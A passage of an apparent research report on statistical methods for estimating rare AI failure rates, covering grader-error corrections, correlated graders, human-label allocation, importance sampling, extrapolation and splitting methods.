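### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a real failure. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a safe output. If h(z) is the rate at which the grader reports failures in scenario z, then

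h(z) = Se × f(z) + (1 − Sp) × [1 − f(z)]

The first term counts the failures that the grader catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for f(z) gives

f(z) = [h(z) − (1 − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count a correct answer as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

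In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from outputs that people have labelled. With n graded runs, m₀ labelled safe outputs and m₁ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[h(1 − h)/n + (1 − f)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Only the first term shrinks as the evaluator adds runs.

### Why rare failures are so hard to correct

Suppose a system fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. The reported failure rate is

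0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.011

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001, and the automated grader flags 90% of real failures and 1% of non-failures. The measured failure rate is then 0.01089, about 11 times the true rate, and more than 90% of the reported failures are false alarms. If the evaluator knows both of the grader's error rates exactly, they can recover the true failure rate: (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001.

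Now suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity from 500 labelled safe outputs. Even with unlimited runs and a known sensitivity, the standard error is

(0.999/0.89) × √(0.99 × 0.01/500) ≈ 0.005

or five times the rate the evaluator wants to measure. The grader should wrongly flag about five of the 500 outputs. If it happens to flag three, the corrected failure rate is 0.55%, and if it flags seven, the corrected rate is −0.35%. Reducing the standard error to 0.0002 would take about 310,000 labels. People could reach the same accuracy without any grader by labelling about 25,000 random outputs.

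Negative rates occur in practice too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Other corrections use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's average over all outputs and subtracts its average error on a labelled random sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

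estimate = mean human label + λ × (grader's mean on unlabelled outputs − grader's mean on labelled outputs)

The weight λ is small when the grader's verdicts carry little information about the truth. In this example the best λ is about 0.08, and using the grader would only reduce the number of human labels needed from 25,000 to about 23,000.

The problem is much milder for a tail scenario that fails 20% of the time:

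| | True rate 0.1% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reported by the grader | 1.09% | 18.8% |
| Reported rate divided by true rate | 10.9 | 0.94 |
| Standard error from 500 safe labels | 0.50 points | 0.40 points |
| The same error relative to the true rate | 500% | 2% |
| Value of one human label with PPI++, in labels without a grader | 1.08 | 5.9 |

The last row assumes that far more outputs are graded automatically than are labelled by humans. In the tail, 1,000 human labels combined with many automated grades are as informative as 5,900 human labels alone.

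*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content every day. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct the measured rate once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of it. By that rule, the 0.1% scenario in the table needs correction and the 20% scenario does not.

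### How well the corrections work

Lee and colleagues simulated a weaker grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They used 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones. Confidence intervals based on raw grades almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But on real chatbot comparisons, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone.

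*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the corrections on three pairs of chatbots, with two graders and 41 to 49 human labels per pair. In three of the six pair-grader combinations, nominal 90% intervals from raw grades never contained the true win rate. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide and so excluded few possible values. PPI++ intervals had close to the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide.

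Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test data, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both, whereas ordinary PPI becomes biased. This difference matters for adaptive sampling, which collects more outputs from failure-prone scenarios. However, an evaluator who knows each output's chance of being labelled can reweight the labels, which removes the main objection to PPI.

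Most of these experiments involved common outcomes, such as win rates near 50%. In the simulations, the lowest nonzero failure rate was 5%, so the results don't show how well the corrections work when failures are rare.

### When grading errors cluster

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in every scenario, h(z) rises steadily with f(z), so the grader's errors don't change the ranking of scenarios. The evaluator can then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the tail quantile and tail average. If the error rates differ between scenarios, the ranking can be wrong, and applying one formula to every score cannot correct it because the order stays the same.

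In the earlier set of 10,000 tasks, 40 fail half the time, 60 fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the true tail quantile is 10% and the true tail average is 42%. Suppose 100 of the safe tasks require the agent to delete old files, and the grader wrongly flags 60% of these outputs as sabotage but grades everything else correctly. Its specificity over the whole test set is still 99.4%, but the 50 worst reported scores all come from safe tasks, and both tail estimates are 60%. The global correction only lowers them to 59.8%.

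Adaptive allocation makes the grader's false alarms more harmful. The 100 tasks resemble one another, so a few false alarms raise the emulator's predictions for all of them. A rule designed to estimate the tail average then sends most of the later runs to tasks on which the AI never fails.

False negatives have the opposite effect. Suppose the grader catches only 10% of the failures in the 40 severe tasks and makes no other mistakes. Those tasks now appear to fail 5% of the time, less often than the 60 milder ones. The emulator screens them out, and the evaluator reports a tail average of 10% instead of 42%. Correcting all results for the grader's overall sensitivity of 31% would raise both the tail quantile and the tail average to 32.5%, which is too high for the quantile and too low for the average. The evaluator would still have the wrong list of worst tasks.

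Real error rates vary a lot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had graders judge the reasoning behind answers to multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed. These are the results for the grader Mistral Large, counting a wrong answer as a failure:

| Subject | Failures caught, Gemma 3 | Failures caught, Qwen 2.5 | False alarms, Gemma 3 | False alarms, Qwen 2.5 |
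|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51% | 57% | 11% | 5% |
| Biology | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1% |
| Law | 28% | 34% | 14% | 16% |
| Engineering | 64% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

In biology, the grader wrongly failed a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction using Qwen's error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Reusing error rates from an earlier version of a system could cause the same kind of error as applying Qwen's rates to Gemma.

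### Using several graders

Adding graders helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By the same formula as for correlated runs, nine graders are worth

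9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was no more accurate than the best single grader, apart from a negligible 0.2-point gain on one of the three main datasets. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

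*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among graders, with ten equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The graders still shared errors even when they differed in model family, prompt style and training seed.

Shared errors matter even more when failures are rare. Two independent graders that each wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs would both flag the same one only 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.391, they would do so about 0.4% of the time, which is still four times a true failure rate of 0.1%. (Kohli measured that correlation on questions where each grader was wrong about 30% of the time, so it may be different for rare false alarms.)

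### Where to spend the human labels

Since one global correction is not enough, people need to check the grader where its mistakes would affect the tail. A workable procedure is:

1. Define a failure in writing. In the pilot, have people check every output the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.
2. Before each large batch, have people check some outputs from the scenarios due to receive it.
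3. Have people grade the random reserve, the runs spread over scenarios regardless of the emulator's predictions.
4. Estimate error rates separately for groups of similar scenarios, correct the averages and refit the emulator.
5. At the end, have people grade a new random sample of outputs from the estimated tail.

The definition of failure matters because some apparent grading errors are disagreements about what counts as a failure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether graders flagged answers that repeated a planted false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 flagged answers that did not repeat the claim. None was a clear false alarm, and 22 contained some other real error. At Pinterest, most false alarms involve borderline content.

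Checking flagged outputs is an efficient way to get a good lower limit on the failure rate, but the upper limit remains poor. In 100,000 runs of the system that fails 0.1% of the time, the grader would flag about 1,090 outputs, of which 90 would be real failures. If people check them all, the evaluator knows the rate of confirmed failures to within about 0.01 percentage points, without estimating specificity. But the grader would also miss about ten failures among the 98,900 outputs it passed. A random check of 1,000 of these would probably find none, which would show only that fewer than about 0.3% of passed outputs are failures.

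Labeling a few outputs by hand can also stop the budget from going to the file-deletion tasks. If people read 20 random flagged outputs from those tasks and find no real failures, they can be 95% confident that at most 14% of the flags are correct. The grader flags 60% of the outputs, so the rate of real, flagged failures is at most about 8%, which is below the tail quantile of 10%.

The random reserve is the main protection against missed failures. As calculated earlier, 1,000 single runs would probably include a failure from the 40 severe tasks, but if the automated grader misses it, people have to grade the runs themselves to find it.

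Labels chosen this way need weights. If a tail output has a 1 in 10 chance of being labelled and other outputs have a 1 in 500 chance, each labelled tail output should count 10 times and each of the others 500 times. Without weights, checking mainly flagged outputs would make the grader's sensitivity look too high, because its missed failures would rarely be in the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by a model's reported confidence and labels a random sample from each group. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because its validity depends only on random sampling within groups and correct weights. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also groups outputs by the grader's confidence, and one version of its method uses the estimated uncertainty within each group to decide how to divide the labels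 among them.

An evaluator using a Rogan-Gladen correction also has to divide the labels between safe outputs and failures. In the example above, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule gives a best ratio of about 29 safe outputs per failure when the true failure rate is 0.1%, and 1.4 when it is 20%.

Individual scenarios will rarely have enough human labels to estimate the grader's error rate separately for each one. *Skewed Score* (2025) proposes Bayesian models that estimate the scores and the grader's biases together. Hierarchical versions of these models share information across groups and allow for differences between individual items. Another option is to fit a second emulator to the differences between human and automated grades.

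### Including the labels' uncertainty in the interval

Suppose each of the 50 tail scenarios fails 20% of the time and gets 1,000 graded runs. After correction for grading errors, run noise gives each scenario a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which falls to 0.2 points for the average of all 50. If the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates from 500 safe outputs and 100 failures, uncertainty in those estimates contributes a standard error of 0.8 points, which averaging does not reduce because every scenario's correction uses the same estimates. An interval based only on run noise would be about a quarter of the correct width.

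The evaluator can add this shared error to the emulator's noise matrix Δ, as with the session effects described earlier. It is simpler to resample the labelled outputs many times, each time recalculating the error rates, refitting the emulator and recomputing the tail estimate. The spread of these estimates then includes the uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

An ordinary interval can also be too narrow if the evaluator checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops. Its simulations use three graders on 10,000 items, with a target of 2,000 human labels.

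None of these intervals accounts for the grader changing partway through the evaluation. All five model version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five. Evaluators can likewise save a fixed set of the AI system's outputs and regrade them with every batch. Because these outputs stay the same, any consistent shift in their grades must come from the grader.

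## Other methods for estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Several other methods estimate rare failures from fewer runs. Some choose inputs that are likely to fail, some make failures more common among a model's outputs, and one extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test. Their published reductions in runs range from none to more than 800-fold, but are hard to compare because the methods estimate different quantities. The methods cover only two of the four targets defined earlier, the overall failure rate and the worst score among n queries. Some instead estimate the failure rate of a single prompt or the share of scenarios past a fixed limit. All of them depend on accurate grading as much as an emulator does.

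### Learning which inputs fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models fail at easy arithmetic word problems. "Five-nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000 runs. Measuring a failure rate that low to within a tenth of its value would take about ten million random runs. The researchers wrote nine problem templates and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers.

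The failures were highly concentrated. In three cases, a single parameter value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a template. For example, on a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

An evaluator can exploit this with importance sampling, which means drawing failure-prone inputs more often and then reweighting the results. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing version z in the original test, and Q(z) its probability under the new sampling plan. With Yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the overall failure rate is

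(1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

If Q draws a version ten times as often as P does, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can draw every version that might fail.

Kim and colleagues found a good Q with the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with every value of each parameter equally likely.
2. Draw versions from Q, run the model on them and keep the failures.
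3. Weight each failure by P(z)/Q(z), and calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each parameter value.
4. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 ten times, then mix some of the original distribution P back into Q.

If a value appears in 5% of versions but 80% of failures, the first update raises its probability from 5% to 12.5%. The mixing in step 5 limits the weights. If 10% of draws come from P, no failure can have a weight above 10.

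Even when failures are concentrated, oversampling may not greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If one value causes 82% of failures and the rest are spread evenly, oversampling that value can reduce the number of runs by a factor of at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6, however rare the value is. This is because the evaluator still has to find the other 18% of failures by ordinary sampling.

Most of the savings that Kim and colleagues reported were between 1 and 17 times, and a few were slightly below 1. The exception was a saving of 156 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. That result depended on majority voting, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts. With 4 votes the saving on this template was 1.06 times, with 8 it was 2.75, and with 16 it was 156. (With more of P mixed in, the figure for 16 votes was 83 to 85.)

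Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes but leaves its consistent ones. Suppose a model's wrong answers to a question all agree, and a tie counts as a failure, as it did in this study. With 16 votes, the vote will fail less than once in a million attempts on a question that the model gets wrong 5% of the time, but 97% of the time on one that it gets wrong 70% of the time. The remaining failures come from fewer inputs, which makes them easier to target. However, the estimate then applies only to a system that votes, and it leaves out many failures that a user who receives a single answer will see. Kim and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well without voting.

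The reported inference counts also include each input only once, however many answers the model generates for the vote, so 10,000 inferences with 16 votes each require 160,000 answers. This doesn't affect the comparison with uniform sampling at the same number of votes, but it understates the total compute.

Two other choices may have made the savings look larger. The experiments drew votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per input instead of generating new ones, so an input whose stored answers were all correct could never fail. Each reported saving also comes from the best-performing sample sizes among those whose intervals had close to the right coverage, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true failure rate can't choose sample sizes this way.

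Like an emulator, this method uses early failures to direct later runs. It is simpler because it needs no kernel and works directly with pass/fail results. However, it adjusts each parameter separately, so it can only roughly target failures that depend on a combination of values. For example, one of Gemini's repeated mistakes was in multiplying 35 by 43. The method can draw each number more often, but it will then also draw many versions that contain only one of them. A round with no failures leaves Q unchanged, so the first rounds have to be large when failures are very rare. If the failure rate is 0.03%, a round of 500 runs has an 86% chance of finding none.

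### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest failure probability among many queries from a test on far fewer. They convert each query's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is how the tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves, and extreme value theory shows that the tails of many other distributions approach the same form. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds, and the corresponding failure probability, are then

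ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper's printed formula for ψ(n) has the wrong sign on b.)

Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again. The forecast failure probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

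For harmful requests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

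Most of these tests avoided repeated sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku did use it, and the forecasts for the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average.

The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the tested tasks. In the earlier set of 10,000 tasks, 40 fail half the time, 60 fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. A typical random sample of 1,000 would contain four of the first group and six of the second. A line fitted to these ten tasks predicts a 97% failure rate for the worst of the 10,000, but no task fails more than half the time. A sample of 100 would usually contain too few failing tasks to fit a line, since a task that never fails has a score of minus infinity.

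Extrapolation addresses the error from having too few scenarios, which an emulator can't reduce, but each query still needs the same number of runs. Both the method and the tests by Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

### Making failures more common in the outputs

An evaluator may also want to know how often one particular prompt fails. If the answer is once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no failures. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a more failure-prone version of the model and use importance weights to recover the original model's failure rate. An output x counts in proportion to

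p(x | z) / q(x | z)

where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the failure-prone version. If 50 of 500 outputs are failures and the original model is a thousandth as likely to produce each of them, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

These estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights and the probability of every token, so a developer could use it but most outside evaluators of a commercial model could not.

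Long outputs make the weights unstable. An output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so a consistent 1% difference per token becomes a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning. They suggest ways to extend the method to longer interactions, but an agent rollout can contain many thousands of tokens.

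False alarms can also make the estimates unstable. The failure-prone model rarely produces some of the original model's ordinary safe outputs, so those outputs get large weights when they do appear. If the grader wrongly flags one as a failure, that one mistake can dominate the estimate.

One of Angell and colleagues' results is a problem for emulators that use text embeddings. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. An embedding model would probably place these two wordings close together, so the emulator would predict similar scores for them.

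Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also sample from a modified model, and tested events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method used over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling on average, even including the computation needed to prepare the modified model. The difference is so large partly because ordinary sampling is impractical for events this rare. Each estimate used only 128 samples, and 95% of the estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. These tests used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and measured how often particular tokens appeared, which a program can check without a grader.

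### Splitting rare failures into stages

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but pause it at several points while it writes. They group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copy some and drop others so that each group has about the same number of outputs.

Suppose there are 100 partial outputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them look likely to fail. The method replaces those four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.04, and keeps 50 of the other 96 to share the remaining 0.96. If ten of the 50 copies fail and none of the other outputs do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.04/50, or 0.8%. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the partial outputs, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

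In a test on a small story-writing model, where the probability of a toxic story was about one in 80,000, the best version grouped outputs using the model's internal states and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping them only by the toxicity scores of the unfinished text was worse than ordinary sampling, with an efficiency of 0.38.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each. Across three categories of harmful request, the average estimates from Liu and colleagues' method differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method differed by 31% to 129%. Each average covers only five repeats.

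The evaluator can also reuse the samples after widening the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the version that had been most efficient in the story test kept its error below 4%, while the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%. The failure-prone model's outputs were concentrated on failures under the old definition, so they included too few of the milder failures that now counted. With agents, however, the evaluator would have to copy the test environment, including its files and running programs, every time Liu and colleagues' method copied a partial rollout.

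Multilevel splitting expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 10% of cases pass a first level, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, six levels reach an event with a probability of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this method to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It split on the model's internal states because text is hard to change in small steps. Methods that searched over text often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero.

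Parulekar and Liu tested models with only one to four layers. Their estimates can be biased because the method samples from a distribution fitted to the internal states rather than from the states that real inputs produce. Splitting needs a score that shows how close each case came to failing, which a pass/fail grade doesn't provide.

### Simulated driving tests

Testing self-driving software is closer to the insurance problem. A driving scenario often has a few continuous parameters, such as another car's speed or distance. The simulator can also measure how close the car came to a crash, not just whether it crashed. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), a typical example, uses a Gaussian process to predict a danger measure, such as the time to collision, from the scenario's parameters and to choose which scenarios to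 simulate next.

Many driving studies try to find failures without estimating how common they are. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a simulator that takes little compute with a more realistic one. Across three scenarios, it found 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as a search assisted by a surrogate model. Engineers can use these failures to fix the software. But the search looks for dangerous conditions, so the share of its simulations that fail is not the failure rate on the road.

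Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo used a Gaussian process for both purposes in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They had 44,911 recorded segments of driving, each with 32 simulated rollouts, and described each segment with 12 numbers. To score a segment, they took the shortest time to collision in each rollout, then the 25th percentile of those 32 times. They set the limit on this score so that 1% of segments counted as near-accidents.

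The emulator was first trained on simulations of only 20 segments, then on two more batches of 15, sometimes with five rollouts per segment instead of 32 to save money. An importance sampler then drew about 2,250 segments, favouring those that the emulator predicted were likely near-accidents. Reweighting keeps the estimated rate unbiased even if the emulator is wrong, as long as every segment has some chance of selection.

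This sample contained 51% of all the near-accident segments, compared with 5% for random selection. The variance of the estimated rate was about 16 times lower than the Monte Carlo baseline's. However, that baseline sampled segments by randomly assigned scores, which appears to have made it noisier than simple random sampling. A simple random sample of the same size should have about a third of the baseline's variance, so the reduction in variance relative to simple random sampling is closer to fivefold.

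Sinha and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method, which found only 10% of the near-accidents and had five times the variance of their own method. They explain that it tends to concentrate on some failure regions and neglect the others. An emulator can have the same problem if it misses a cluster of failures.

An AI evaluator could copy most of this design, but Sinha and colleagues caution that the method needs a real-valued score. Time to collision is such a score, and it shows which safe segments were nearly unsafe. When an agent completes a task without cheating, evaluators usually have no comparable measure of how close it came to cheating.

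### Combining these methods with an emulator

The table compares the methods with the insurance emulator. Each method's savings are relative to ordinary sampling of the same quantity, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | What it estimates | What the evaluator needs | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance emulator (Risk and Ludkovski) | Tail quantile and tail average of a fixed list | Numbers describing each scenario | About 100 times |
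| Cross-entropy sampling, by Kim and colleagues | Overall failure rate after voting | Inputs with adjustable parameters | Mostly 1 to 17 times, once 156 |
| Gumbel extrapolation, by Jones and colleagues | Worst failure probability among n queries | Failure probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries |
| Output-level importance sampling, by Angell and colleagues | Failure rate of one prompt | Model weights and token probabilities | 10 to 20 times |
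| Output-level importance sampling, by Yang and colleagues | Probability of an event for one prompt | Model weights | Over 800 times below 10⁻⁷ |
| Weighted ensemble, by Liu and colleagues | Failure rate of one prompt | Control of partial outputs, and internal states for the best results | About 2 times at best in the story test |
| Multilevel splitting, by Parulekar and Liu | Share of inputs that trigger a given token | Internal states | No single figure |
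| Emulator with importance sampling, by Sinha and colleagues | Share of scenarios past a fixed limit | Numbers describing each scenario, and a real-valued score | About 5 times over simple random sampling |

Importance sampling over scenarios is the most natural partner for an emulator, because it can correct the emulator's mistakes. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, combine the two in one procedure. The emulator predicts which inputs will fail, and the procedure draws most new inputs from the predicted failure regions and some from the original distribution. The final estimate has two parts:

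failure rate = average of the emulator's predictions + average of (actual result − prediction)

Both averages use importance weights. The first needs no runs, so it can cover a huge number of inputs. The second uses only the inputs the analyst has run and removes the emulator's bias.

On a test function with two inputs, their procedure started with five points that missed three of the four failure regions, and found all four within 45 evaluations. The failure probability was about 9 in 100,000, and the estimate settled after roughly 200 evaluations. Random sampling would most likely have found no failures in that many evaluations. The function was noise-free, so a single evaluation showed for certain whether an input failed.

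With pass/fail runs, the same correction works for the overall failure rate, because a single run is an unbiased measurement of a scenario's score. Suppose an emulator finds the 60 milder tasks in the earlier test set but misses the 40 severe ones. It would predict an overall rate of 0.06% instead of 0.26%. One run on each of 1,000 random tasks would correct the error on average, but with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.20-point correction. The correction can't be applied directly to the tail quantile, because run-to-run noise would again push some mild scenarios above the cutoff.

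Output-level importance sampling and weighted ensembles both give an unbiased estimate of one scenario's score. In an emulator, the analyst can use that estimate in place of the average of ordinary runs and put its variance in the noise matrix Δ. The acquisition rule still determines which scenarios to run. Using these estimates would help most when failures are rare even in the worst scenarios. If the tail starts at a failure rate of 10%, ordinary runs already produce plenty of failures there.

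The cross-entropy method could generate the pilot runs for tasks with adjustable parameters. It would give the emulator more failures to learn from than a random pilot of the same size. The emulator could use those runs without importance weights, because it models each scenario's score and not how often the scenario occurs.

Extrapolation would be the last step. The Gumbel fit needs accurate failure rates for only the ten worst scenarios, and an emulator directs runs to the worst scenarios. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping queries that are unlikely to have the highest scores. The evaluator should fit the line to scenarios that have each been run many times, because shrinkage would otherwise pull the highest scores down and make the forecast for a larger set of queries too low.

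## Testing the method against uniform sampling and checking its estimate

No published study appears to compare emulator-directed sampling with uniform sampling for estimating the tail quantiles of language-model or agent failures. A few recent studies are similar, but they either estimate something else or don't use an emulator.

### The closest existing comparisons

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average result in the worst 10% of individual runs of a language-model workflow. In one set of tests, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then reviews its answer several times. Each review depends only on the current answer and the model's stated confidence, so an evaluator can start from any of 91 states without running the earlier steps. The method begins with a uniform pilot, estimates how much each state contributes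 to uncertainty about the tail average, and divides the remaining runs accordingly. The tests replayed stored model responses and counted the pilot toward the budget.

The plain version sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. With six model calls per workflow, its mean squared error was 38% higher for Qwen3-4B and 77% higher for GLM4-32B, because small pilots missed rare outcomes and left important states with too few runs. A second version also took into account how often the workflow reaches each state, and its error was 6–9% of uniform sampling's. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline here, because it allocates as many runs to states that the workflow almost never reaches as to common ones. Complete runs of the workflow are a fairer comparison. On financial questions with three calls, the second version did better than complete runs for Phi-4-mini at the larger budgets but worse for Qwen3-4B.

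*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compares ways of finding failures in 70 airline customer-service tasks, using 824 stored rollouts of a GPT-4o agent. The paper weights failures by their possible consequences, so failing a task with an irreversible action counts five times as much as failing a lookup. With 50 rollouts, the best method found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, compared with 25% for uniform allocation. Part of that gain came from knowing the weights in advance. The paper's cost figures imply a smaller difference in the unweighted counts, about 44 failures versus 22.

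Their best method also used a regression on task features to predict failures in tasks it had not yet run, much as an emulator would. The regression added only 5% to the weighted total at 50 rollouts and made no detectable difference from 150 rollouts on. This agent failed more than 40% of the time, and an emulator might help more when failures are rare.

Two other studies estimate related probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution make a model use more than a given amount of resources. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a Gaussian process to find a system's failures and estimate their overall probability.

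### A fair test with stored runs

To compare the methods properly, an evaluator needs scenarios with known scores. For example, they can run each of 3,000 tasks 500 times, store the graded results, and treat each task's failure rate as its true score. Each method then draws its runs from the stored results, so the evaluator can repeat the comparison a thousand times without running new rollouts.

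That would take 1.5 million rollouts, but similar data already exist for single prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater collected about 854,000 graded outputs per model in their 150-run experiment. The Gemma results are probably the better test of rare failures, because only 290 of the 5,694 prompts ever failed, and those failed about 12% of the time on average. The automated grader's labels matched a human's on only 80% of 200 responses. This matters less for comparing sampling methods, since they would all estimate the failure rate measured by the same grader.

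The test needs four arms to show where any savings come from:

| | Scores from each scenario's own runs | Scores from the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal runs for every scenario** | Baseline | Shows the gain from smoothing |
| **Adaptive runs** | Shows the gain from choosing runs | Shows the combined gain |

At 10,000 runs, the insurance study had results for only three of these arms, with none for adaptive runs without an emulator.

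The arms without an emulator should still shrink each score towards the overall mean, for instance with a beta prior fitted to the pilot. Otherwise the emulator would get credit for shrinkage that doesn't depend on similarity between scenarios. The evaluator can also rerun the emulator with the scenarios' inputs shuffled, since any advantage that remains can't come from similarity.

All four arms should have the same total cost, including pilot runs, human labels, computing time and any runs used to test the emulator's inputs. Suppose a graded rollout costs $0.50 and a human label costs $3. If the adaptive arm needs 1,000 more labels than the uniform arm, the uniform arm should get 6,000 more rollouts.

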